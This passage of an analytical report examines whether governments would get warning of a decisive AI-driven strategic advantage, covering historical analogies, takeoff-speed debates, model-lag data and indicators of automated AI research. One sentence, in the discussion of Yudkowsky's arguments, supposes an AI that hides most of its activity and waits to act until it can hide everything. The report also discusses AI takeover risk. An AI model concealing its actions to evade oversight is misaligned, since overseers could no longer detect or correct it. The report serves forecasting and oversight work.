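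The timing of the productivity surge also depended on events outside electrical engineering. The real price of electric power fell by 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, but by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920, as large regional utilities replaced small local plants. First the First World War and later new laws cut off mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose 50% to 70% relative to prices in about a decade. The 1920s were also a good time to invest in new factories. A forecaster in 1900 would have had to foresee a world war and a change in immigration law to date the surge correctly.

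Early data would have been discouraging even if adoption had followed a predictable curve. David points out that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after half of an industry has adopted it. Suppose an electrified factory needs 25% less labor and capital for the same output (an invented figure), and adoption follows an S-shaped curve:

productivity growth ∝ 0.25 × x(1 − x) / (1 − 0.25x)

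The boost to growth peaks when about 54% of industry has switched. At 5%, the share in 1899, the boost is only a sixth of that peak.

An observer in 1900 could have told a good deal about what kind of technology electricity was, because it already powered lamps, trams, telephones and machines. This range of uses was visible decades before electricity's effect on productivity. Ding and Dafoe found that many people still expected electrical weapons.

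Historians still argue about the size of the effect. The original census forms were destroyed, making it hard to measure what happened inside factories, so *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) uses North Carolina's state reports for 1905 to 1926. Ristuccia and Solomou use electricity to challenge the theory that a general-purpose technology must bring a lasting rise in productivity. David warns against predicting the path of computers from that of electricity, because their similar pace may be a coincidence.

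### Computing had uses that outsiders could not see

Early computing suggests that a technology with many civilian uses can still give someone a hidden advantage, although the example of electricity might suggest otherwise. In early 1944, British codebreakers began using Colossus, an electronic machine that the engineer Tommy Flowers had designed to help break the German high command's cipher. They had ten by the end of the war. Britain then dismantled most of them and kept their existence secret until the 1970s.

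An outsider in 1946 could read about ENIAC, an electronic computer that the US Army had paid for to calculate artillery tables and presented to the press that February. It looked like a very fast calculator for engineers and scientists. Nothing about it revealed that Britain had already used electronic computing, in a machine called Colossus, to read an enemy's most secret messages. Britain had a strong reason to keep Colossus secret, because a country that knew its cipher was vulnerable would change it. Colossus shows that a technology's strategic use can stay hidden, although the advantage it gave, while large, could not win the war without armies and factories.

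Public-key cryptography stayed hidden almost as long. With earlier ciphers, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages. Public-key methods let anyone encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed the idea in 1970, and Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. American academics independently discovered the same principles and began publishing them in 1976. Their work became the basis of most internet security, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie*.

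GCHQ disclosed that it had been first in December 1997, when it released the first of six internal papers, as Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* recounts. It had therefore been ahead for about six years, and counts of published papers or patents could not have revealed this. The public learned of the lead 21 years after it ended.

But GCHQ doesn't seem to have gained much power from its lead. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the agency did not see the discovery as a way to solve the problem of distributing keys, and did not think of digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. Those needs were obvious to people trying to secure business and private communications, but few of them knew about the discovery. A spy who read the file in 1975 would have found interesting mathematics but could easily have missed its importance.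 Because secrecy can slow an owner's understanding of its own technology, a secret lead in capability may not give the owner more power.

### Evidence that people had but did not recognize

Outsiders could see evidence of fission, though not of Colossus, and many experts still dismissed the danger. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor*, the classic study of this problem, examines Japan's 1941 attack. It distinguishes signals, the clues to what an enemy will actually do, from noise, the information that points elsewhere. US agencies held many of the signals, but other reports suggested that Japan would advance into Siberia or southward. Bureaucracy delayed some information, security rules kept some from people who needed it, and nobody connected the signals. The book's foreword attributes the failure to "a poverty of expectations", a fixation on familiar dangers at the expense of likely ones.

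Szilard and Fermi had the same problem in 1939, with far less noisy evidence. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work and taking precautions. They worked at the same university and knew the same results, so better data would not have ended their disagreement unless it settled whether a chain reaction was possible.

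Cynthia Grabo, a US warning analyst for 30 years, drew a related lesson from Cold War crises. Her *Anticipating Surprise* treats warning as a judgment about probabilities, which a compilation of facts can't replace. Leaders may prefer to wait for certainty. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that military plans should not depend on an unmistakable warning. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models the analyst's choice between warning now and waiting to learn more.

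These lessons apply only partly to AI. The Japanese government planned the attack on Pearl Harbor for a particular day. A company automating its research may not know whether this will give it a decisive advantage, so there may be no plan for an analyst to uncover.

### How much can three cases support?

Three selected cases can disprove a simple rule, but they can't show how often warning fails. Fission shows that a weapon may be coming even while research is published openly, and that a sudden halt in publication can precede any large program. Computing shows that a technology in wide civilian use can also have hidden strategic uses. A more complicated rule could still fit all three cases.

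Fission, electricity and computing are also a biased sample, because they are famous for having mattered so much. A fair test would include technologies that experts expected to transform war but that did little. Even if the three had been a random sample, and outsiders had failed completely in all of them, the true failure rate could plausibly be as low as 37%, since three failures in a row would then happen 5% of the time. In fact the failures were only partial, because Soviet leaders learned of the bomb program years before Hiroshima, and the breadth of electricity's uses was plain early on. Systematic counts of technological discontinuities are better suited to estimating a failure rate.

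Secrecy biases any such sample in the other direction, because historians can study only the secrets that have been revealed. When GCHQ made its disclosure, Schneier noted that nobody outside the US National Security Agency knew whether it had also discovered public-key cryptography independently.

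## Is the warning gap overstated?

Skeptics of the warning gap think AI will change the balance of power gradually and in public, so outsiders will see the change coming. They argue that weaker versions of a dangerous AI system will appear first, that technologies rarely improve in sudden jumps, that turning ability into power takes time, that rivals are never far behind, and that companies advertise what they build.

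These arguments support three claims that people often run together:

- *Continuous capability*: AI systems improve without large jumps.
- *Continuous strategic effect*: the power that AI gives its owner also grows without large jumps.
- *Enough time*: governments have long enough to respond between the first clear signs and the moment when it is too late.

Only the claim about time would close the warning gap by itself. Capability can improve continuously while its strategic effect jumps. For example, an attacker gains little from tracking missile launchers until it can find nearly all of them. Capability and effect can also both grow continuously but too fast to leave enough warning. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no gaps. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which predicts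 about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

### Weaker versions come first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for continuity in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through it passage by passage in a written debate. The core of the argument is short:

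1. Before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse.
2. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with almost as much effect on economic growth and military strength.
3. The incredibly capable AI will therefore arrive in a world that AI has already changed beyond recognition, where its owner has less of an advantage.

Christiano's test for this kind of gradual change is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, which no government could miss.

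An economy can pass this test and still change very quickly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI and people do the same kinds of work and AI output triples every year. The table shows this example year by year, assuming human output stays constant.

| Year | AI output relative to human output | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11% | 7% |
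| 3 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 300% | 100% |

Total output almost doubles over the first four years (ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling) and then doubles again in the fifth. Economic statistics could show the extra growth by about the end of the second year, two years before the one-year doubling begins. That lead time is useful only if AI affects the economy before it affects the balance of power.

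Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects abrupt change, rejects the second step of Christiano's argument. He argues that an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, it was almost critical but still almost useless. Similarly, chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery of the human brain, but nothing like 10% of humanity's impact on the world. Christiano had anticipated the point about chimpanzees in his essay. He argued that evolution wasn't selecting them for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers try to make every model as useful as possible, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

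Yudkowsky also argues that incentives can lead to sudden action even when progress is smooth. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would wait to act until it could hide everything. A state likewise has little reason to reveal a new cyberweapon that fails one time in five, so the weaker version may exist without providing any warning.

Events have supported part of Christiano's case. AI systems have solved important mathematical problems, and as far as anyone knows, none has yet given a state a decisive advantage. But the economic boom hasn't come. US output grew by only 2.3% in the year to September 2026.

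Christiano no longer expects ample warning. In November 2026, speaking as a private citizen shortly after joining OpenAI's board, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop their work on better algorithms immediately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano also doubts current governance is mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

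This view is consistent with Christiano's belief that capability grows continuously, since he expects automated research to speed up progress rather than skip stages. But if superintelligence arrived within a year, world output would not have time to double over four years beforehand. The 2018 test could still come out as Christiano predicted if superintelligence then took years to transform production, but the economic warning would come after the shift in power.

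### Sudden jumps are rare

The broadest historical evidence for continuous capability comes from AI Impacts (2015), a research project that searched for sudden jumps in past technologies and last updated its results in 2021. Its method has three steps:

1. Choose a measure, such as the length of the longest bridge span, and fit a trend to past records.
2. When a new record beats the trend, calculate how many years the old trend would have needed to reach it.
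3. Call the jump *large* if the answer is more than 100 years, and *robust* if no plausible reading of the earlier trend would have predicted it.

Explosives had the most extreme result. Over about a thousand years, they went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. At the earlier rate of a fourfold increase every thousand years, reaching that level would have taken about 5,600 more years. AI Impacts estimates about 7,000.

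*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 37 trends and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps and five that caused robust jumps of ten to 100 years. Another 48 events beat a trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too unclear to conclude much from them. The project's later summary reports at least one large, robust jump in 12 of 38 trends.

The researchers chose trends that they thought might contain jumps, so they regard their figures, including the figure of almost a third, as a loose upper bound. Neither of the two AI trends they studied, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around 2012, had a jump of more than ten years. Yudkowsky offers the Go program AlphaGo as a counterexample, because it broke the trend in playing strength with very little new technology.

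Jumps that are rare in any one measure may be fairly common across many. The 38 trends contained 14 large, robust jumps, an average of 0.37 per trend. If the average trend covered 200 years (an invented figure), each trend would have about a 0.2% chance of a jump per year. At that rate, 50 independent measures of military strength would have about a 9% chance of at least one jump in a given year.

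Nuclear weapons also show what can cause an exception. Grace lists a new physical phenomenon, a sudden and massive investment (about $23 billion in 2018 dollars), a late realization that the weapon was possible, and a mechanism that works only above a critical mass. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that people give the physics too much credit, because producing enough uranium and plutonium was a large part of the achievement. AI doesn't depend on a new source of energy, but it shares the massive investment, and automated research may have its own threshold, above which the feedback sustains itself.

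The survey is much weaker evidence about strategic effect, because technical records are often a poor guide to power. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was some 400 years ahead of the trend for warships and lost money for years. Germany's Paris Gun raised the record height for a projectile from about one mile to 25 but achieved little in the First World War. Nuclear weapons changed the balance of power but did not clearly improve explosive energy per dollar, so a survey of cost alone might have missed them.

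Some of the jumps were predictable from a smooth trend in another quantity. Early airplanes were about as fast as ocean liners and improved every year, but they couldn't cross the Atlantic. When their range became long enough in 1919, the speed record for the crossing roughly quadrupled at once. Intercontinental missiles later cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that someone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted this, because a ballistic missile has to reach a certain speed to travel that far.

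This is the best historical reason to think that governments can foresee a threshold effect. But the missile's required speed could be calculated from physics in advance, and there is no comparable way to calculate the level of AI capability at which a cyberattack would become decisive.

### Ability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for gradual change on what happens after a model acquires an ability. In their joint statement with contributors to *AI 2027*, published in Asterisk, they argue that a model can beat every expert on a programming benchmark and still be unable to replace a programmer, because such tests measure the job poorly. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

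They also doubt that a company could build strong AGI in the laboratory. In their view, developers would have to deploy AI, see how it fails in the real world, and improve it, which would limit the pace of progress. If they are right, outsiders could see each obstacle being overcome as products made fewer serious errors, companies removed human checks, regulators approved new uses, and armed forces reorganized around the technology. This would strongly support both continuous strategic effect and enough time.

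The evidence from 2026 is consistent with much of this view. Leading models met only about two-thirds of Epoch's requirements for its own staff's work, and AI increased the amount of programming far more than the number of software releases.

But obstacles to broad adoption may not stop a small group planning a cyberattack with AI. They also matter less inside an AI company, which can give a new model to its own researchers without needing a regulator's approval or customers' trust. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled suggests that a developer can use AI to speed up its research long before most of the economy has adapted.

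How much this speeds up later progress depends on how badly AI research needs real-world feedback. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) divides researchers' judgment into two skills. One is predicting whether a gain in a small experiment will carry over to a large model. Developers can check these predictions and train AI to make them. The other is judging whether a gain in the measured score makes the model more valuable, which is much harder to check.

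The model in *AI Takeoff* predicts that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027 if it learns both skills equally fast. If it learns the harder skill at a sixth of that speed, the date moves to February 2029. That 20-month delay is far shorter than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. However, the model is one person's work and takes much of its structure from the AI Futures Project, so it may leave out other obstacles.

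Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI soon but think it will be slow to change the physical world. To make the disagreement concrete, Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old pace, those fields would then make each year. If the answer is two, rivals would have time to adapt, but if it is 50, their weapons could become obsolete within months.

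Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that AI systems improving their own successors will produce superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the laboratory. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if developers achieve such self-improvement.

### Leads are short

A developer can't dominate its rivals for long if they soon have the same abilities. Epoch AI measured how far the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, lagged behind the best closed ones on its capabilities index. From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the average lag was four months, compared with three months in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

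For each day of the 2026 study, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This method counted a near tie as catching up. When Epoch's test was changed to require a higher estimated score from the open-weight model, the lag grew to six months.

The average gap was eight index points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch's lag is shorter partly because it counts from the last day an older model was still at the frontier, rather than from its release. Epoch also warns that the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the comparison leaves out unreleased closed models.

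Even if the lag stays at exactly four months, it represents a larger gap in scores when progress speeds up. Suppose the leading score normally rises by two points a month, so a four-month lag is a gap of eight points. If the leader doubles its pace and the best open-weight models still match each of its scores four months later, the gap grows to 16 points. If the open-weight models instead double their pace at the same time as the leader, the gap stays at eight points and the lag shrinks to two months.

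The lag is also slow to change when only the leader speeds up, for example to four points a month while the follower continues at two.

| Months after the leader speeds up | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 24 | 6 |
| 12 | 32 | 8 |

For the first four months, the gap in points doubles but the lag stays the same, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before speeding up. An analyst who watched only the lag would see nothing unusual. The gap in points widens as soon as the leader speeds up, although a point may not represent the same amount of improvement at every level.

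Short lags are good evidence against a lead that lasts for years. They are weaker evidence that governments have enough time, because a leader may need only a few months to use its advantage. Rivals also need time to turn a downloaded model into trained staff, computing power and working defenses. And if the leader's pace has doubled, a lag that Epoch measured in spring is a poor guide to the lag the following winter.

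### Companies advertise what they have

Competition makes it hard for AI companies to keep a breakthrough quiet, because impressive results attract the customers, investors and skilled staff they need. OpenAI announced mathematical results from models it hadn't released, and Anthropic disclosed that it had Model 2. After Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Anthropic used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Google soon followed with proofs of its own.

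Cryptography offers a more strategic example. In early December 2026, US security agencies and eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, issued separate statements on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. They urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the situation as serious but still unclear. Intelligence services would normally want to keep an ability to break codes secret, as Britain did with Colossus, but in this case the government and the companies warned the public.

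That is evidence that companies and governments sometimes disclose a strategically important advance. But outsiders can count only disclosed advances, and they can't tell from the warning how long anyone had known about an advance. The incentive to advertise also weakens if a model becomes worth more for research than for sale.

Advertising creates another problem, because people learn to discount it. Many forecasters took Anthropic's signs of acceleration seriously only after METR checked the company's data. Their caution was understandable, since a company with nothing new also has reason to sound as if it is ahead.

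Both camps in the joint statement agreed that rapid AI progress in secret could be catastrophic. They asked governments to look out for it and wanted information about capabilities and safety incidents to reach the public quickly.

### What both camps expected in November 2025

The joint statement grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where several of its authors spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. This supports the argument for a warning gap, because people with very different theories of AI expected to see much the same evidence over the next few years.

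By early December 2026, some of those shared expectations already looked wrong.

| Shared expectation | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI might saturate all the main benchmarks of the time by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even ARC-AGI-3 | Largely borne out, and early: GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| AI might still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Consistent so far: the best models still make occasional mistakes on questions most people find easy |
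| Before strong AGI, AI will spread gradually through the economy | Borne out so far: US growth and employment look fairly ordinary |
| Before strong AGI, AI won't work by itself for long periods | Doubtful: AI completes some week-long software tasks |
| Automating part of AI research will speed it up, but not dramatically | Doubtful: progress at Anthropic roughly doubled while people still directed the research |
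| In early 2029, AI will still be unable to discover new science independently | Contradicted in mathematics, but not yet in laboratory science |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Undecided, but the *AI 2027* side now expects it sooner |

The result in mathematics depends partly on what "independently" means. A mathematician guided Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, but OpenAI's model attempted thousands of problems, too many for people to have closely guided its work on each one.

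The errors were all underestimates of capability, which advanced faster than both camps expected. Adoption stayed roughly on course, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of diffusion. But they shared the mistaken expectation about discovery, so agreement between opposing experts doesn't make a forecast reliable.

Forecasts of when strong AGI will arrive have moved both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, the middle estimates of the three authors who later signed the joint statement were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November they had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033. A year later, after METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its dates sharply earlier. A government that had relaxed when the forecasts moved later in 2025 would have lost a year of preparation.

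Near-term predictions now differ more. In a November 2026 conversation, Daniel Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil expected AI that could beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives 2040 as Erdil's middle estimate for full automation. Events in 2027 should help show whose prediction is more accurate. But if Kokotajlo is right, the decisive evidence that superintelligence is coming will arrive in the same year as superintelligence itself.

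### Would people agree on what they saw?

Governments could have visible signs and plenty of time and still not act. Yudkowsky made this case in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. People can often see or smell smoke before an alarm rings. When it rings, they know everyone else has heard it too, so they can leave without looking foolish.

The essay draws on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of the participants who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that AI would produce many warning signs but no alarm. People could explain away each new achievement, and those who promised to act when the signs became clear had rarely said which signs they meant.

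In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky disputed Christiano's prediction that everyone would probably be "freaking out" before incredibly powerful AI arrived. Covid was obvious and fairly predictable, yet rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once most of their own people had vaccines. Similarly, a smaller attack before September 11, 2001 would not have prompted a proportionate share of the response that followed September 11.

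The autumn of 2026 was a partial test. METR's report changed several prominent forecasts within days, but the forecasters still disagreed. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would make AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

Even so, they agreed that the situation demanded a serious plan whichever of them was right. People can support the same precaution without agreeing on the probability of danger, which weakens Yudkowsky's argument. In the warning about encryption, competing companies and the US government went further and recommended the same response at almost the same time. They could point to a specific danger and an existing remedy. A report that one developer's private lead was growing would contain neither, so officials would need extra time to decide what it meant and what to do.

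## Which indicators would warn earliest and most reliably?

Outsiders can easily see benchmark scores and data-center construction, but these look much the same whether AI is weapon-like or general-purpose. The more useful evidence is inside AI companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how much AI systems automate AI research and what effects this has. It discusses how easily a company could collect each metric, how sensitive the metric is and how it could mislead.

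Chan and colleagues did not design these metrics to tell weapon-like AI from general-purpose AI, so the ratings below are the judgment of this report's author. An asterisk marks a reason that Chan and colleagues also give.

| Indicator | Diagnostic value | Lead time | Who can observe it | Ease of manipulation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | Low | Long | Anyone | Moderate | Scores rise in both worlds; companies can leave out weak results, and questions can leak into training data* |
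| Time horizons | Low to moderate | Long | Anyone, for released models | Low to moderate | Growth fits both worlds, though a stall would count against automated research; METR runs the tests itself |
| Macroeconomic data | Low | Short | Anyone | Low | The figures register diffusion, which may come after a shift in power |
| Total computing power | Low | Long | Outsiders, by estimate | Low | A race, a boom and a bubble all need many chips, and chips are hard to hide |
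| Internal capability scores | High, if several developers report them | Medium | Companies and the evaluators they admit | Moderate | They would reveal a growing private lead, but the company supplies them |
| Share of computing used for AI-run research | Moderate to high | Medium to long | Companies; cloud providers in part | Moderate | It could rise before the research pays off; companies may classify the same work differently* |
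| Measured uplift | Moderate | Medium to long | Evaluators and companies | Low in independent experiments, high in staff surveys | AI has to help researchers before it can speed up research, but rivals may get the same help; self-reports are subjective* |
| AI research acceleration | Moderate for one developer, high across several | Medium | Companies and the evaluators they admit | Moderate | A lead grows only if one developer speeds up more than the others |
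| Military and cyber exercises | High | Short to medium | Armed forces | Moderate | They test who wins, but only with AI that the organizers already have |

No indicator in the table combines high diagnostic value with a long lead time and open access. For now, that supports the argument that there is a warning gap. But companies already hold the data for several of the better indicators, so the gap depends partly on what they choose or are required to disclose.

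Even evaluators with good access rely heavily on what the company gives them. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, relying mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. Distorting 212 scores consistently would be harder than distorting one, but a company could still leave out the tests on which an unreleased model did best.

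### Experiments on uplift

Benchmarks can overstate how useful AI is. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Uplift experiments avoid this problem by measuring how much work people get done.

In its 2025 trial, METR let experienced open-source programmers choose their own tasks, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. AI made the tasks take longer, yet Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, notes that the programmers thought it was speeding them up. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports both sets of results:

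| Group | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, original programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Bowley warns that some people have cited the follow-up as proof of an 18% gain. Both of its confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks on which METR didn't allow AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. Programmers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

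METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than the experiment found. A trial that compares work done with and without AI gets harder to run as AI becomes more useful, so it is likely to fail when a warning matters most.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by comparing two AI models on the same task, so participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't avoid the tasks where it helped most. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

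METR could repeat this with each new model and multiply the results. If the next model were 1.8 times as fast as Fable 5, it would be about 3.2 times as fast as Opus 4.6. But the errors would multiply too. If five comparisons were each off by 20% in the same direction, the combined result could be off by a factor of about 2.5.

The pilot covered one task with a clear measure of success, so it doesn't show whether Fable 5 helps as much with choosing what to research. It also counted only active human time, not time spent waiting for training runs, so an uplift of 1.8 doesn't mean AI progress is 1.8 times as fast. To get early warning of a private lead, evaluators would have to run the experiment with unreleased models.

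Uplift also depends on which work an experiment includes. METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work. In an invented example, an analyst works 40 hours a week and produces one unit of value per hour. AI makes the usual work 1.2 times as fast and cuts the time to build a data dashboard from 20 hours to one. A dashboard is worth two units, which didn't justify 20 hours of work, but the analyst's employer can use five a week. The analyst now spends five hours on dashboards and 35 on the usual work, and produces 52 units a week instead of 40. The uplift is 1.2 on old tasks, 20 on new ones and 1.3 in value, and a company could truthfully publish any of these numbers.

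Staff surveys are easier to run than experiments, and they can be useful even if people exaggerate. Lifland and colleagues point out that the coding uplift reported by Anthropic's staff rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The reported gain above 1 therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, and if employees always report twice the true gain, the true gain also grew 12-fold. A company that asks the same questions every month could therefore detect an acceleration without trusting any single answer. This fails if the exaggeration grows, for instance because enthusiasm for AI spreads through the company. Recorded sessions with AI agents could provide a check. METR used 5,305 sessions from its own technical staff to estimate an upper limit on how much time the agents save.

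### What companies could report about automated research

The most relevant metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed appear below, with their ratings of how easily companies could collect each one and how sensitive it is.

| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Feasibility | Sensitivity | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of computing | Internal agents use more, compared with customers | Moderate to high | High | Customer demand changes, or AI becomes cheaper to run |
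| Computing as a share of R&D spending | The share rises | High | Moderate | Training runs grow, chip prices rise or the company wastes computing |
| Researchers' time | People spend less time on research tasks and more on directing and checking AI | Moderate | Low to moderate | The company's priorities change |
| AI's role in major decisions | Managers adopt AI's advice on training runs with little change | Low to moderate | High | Staff understate AI's role |
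| Permission lists | AI may start training runs or change important code without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Actual practice differs from the written rules |
| Computing efficiency | The computing needed for a given score falls fast and keeps falling | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Better data or larger training runs cause the gain |

These metrics work best together. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on research staff and $4 billion on computing for research. If it adds $5 billion of computing, computing's share of its R&D spending rises from 80% to 90%, whether the money pays for research agents or one huge training run. A breakdown of how the company uses its computing would show which. Chan and colleagues suggest that software could automatically classify the jobs running on a company's chips.

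The number of researchers may be a simpler measure, but it might not fall as a company automates its research. People can become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them, so the company may keep hiring until AI can do nearly everything.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics register automation only after it has happened. This matters less for strategic warning than for managing a laboratory, because a developer would still have to turn faster research into power. A harder problem is that the metrics may barely change during the last step of automation. If people still do the work that used to take 5% of research time, research can go at most 20 times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. If their share falls to 1%, the limit rises to 100 times. Yet the automated share has risen only from 95% to 99%, which evaluators could easily mistake for a rounding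 difference between two quarterly reports. Evaluators would therefore need to list the tasks that still require people and watch each one.

### Faster research is not the same as power

Even perfect measurements of automated research would leave out most of what determines strategic advantage. Rivals may be speeding up just as much, so governments would need the same measurements, defined the same way, from several developers. They would also have to estimate the position of foreign rivals that report nothing.

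Defenses matter as much as the pace of research, but Chan and colleagues note that their metrics don't cover the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Suppose AI cuts the time an attacker needs to exploit a newly published software flaw from ten days to one, while power companies take 30 days to install the fix. The companies are exposed for 29 days instead of 20. If AI also helps them install the fix within a day, they are hardly exposed. Governments could measure how long defenders take to install fixes today, without access to AI companies.

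Deployment is harder to measure because an army can own a model for years without using it well. Useful evidence would include how long a new model takes to reach military units, which decisions commanders let it make, and whether units keep using it after a trial ends.

### Exercises as direct tests

An exercise could measure the effect of AI on a contest more directly. Two teams would have the same training, staff and equipment, but one would use the newest AI model and the other a model from six months earlier. The results would show roughly how much a six-month lead helps in that kind of contest, which no benchmark can measure.

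A decisive advantage would appear quickly. By the rule that a result should be at least two standard errors from an even split, the number of exercises needed depends on how often the team with better AI wins:

| True chance that the team with better AI wins | Exercises needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 400 |
| 70% | 25 |
| 95% | 5 |

If the two sides were evenly matched, a given side would win five times in a row only 3% of the time, so a military would probably notice an overwhelming advantage within a week if the exercise were realistic. It could miss a small advantage for years.

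That condition is hard to meet. In 2020, an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. But the AI received exact information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft would not have. Organizers may also stop a team from using an unexpected method because it would spoil the rest of the exercise, although such a surprise may be what they most need to discover.

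Cyber exercises are cheaper and can be more realistic, since an AI agent can attack copies of a network thousands of times. Some nuclear risks can also be partly tested. For example, a navy could check whether AI can find the navy's own missile submarines in existing sensor data. If it can, a rival with similar sensors might be able to find them too.

No exercise can include a rival's secret model, and a government can test a company's unreleased models only if the company provides them. Armed forces also keep most of the results of their exercises secret, so the public would learn little. A tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imagined situation, can cover AI that doesn't exist yet. METR's researchers spent two hours pretending to have AI with a time horizon of about 200 hours. Such exercises can show which jobs would become bottlenecks, but the results depend on what participants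 assume the AI can do.

### When two signals count as one

Analysts can combine weak indicators into a stronger warning if the indicators are independent, meaning that seeing one doesn't make another more likely, either in a world where AI is weapon-like or in one where it is general-purpose. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability that AI is weapon-like, or odds of 0.25, and each indicator is six times as likely to appear if it is (a likelihood ratio of 6). Seeing one indicator raises the probability to 60%, and seeing two raises it to 90%.

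| Evidence | Calculation | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|
| One signal | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 | 60% |
| Two independent signals | 0.25 × 6 × 6 = 9 | 90% |
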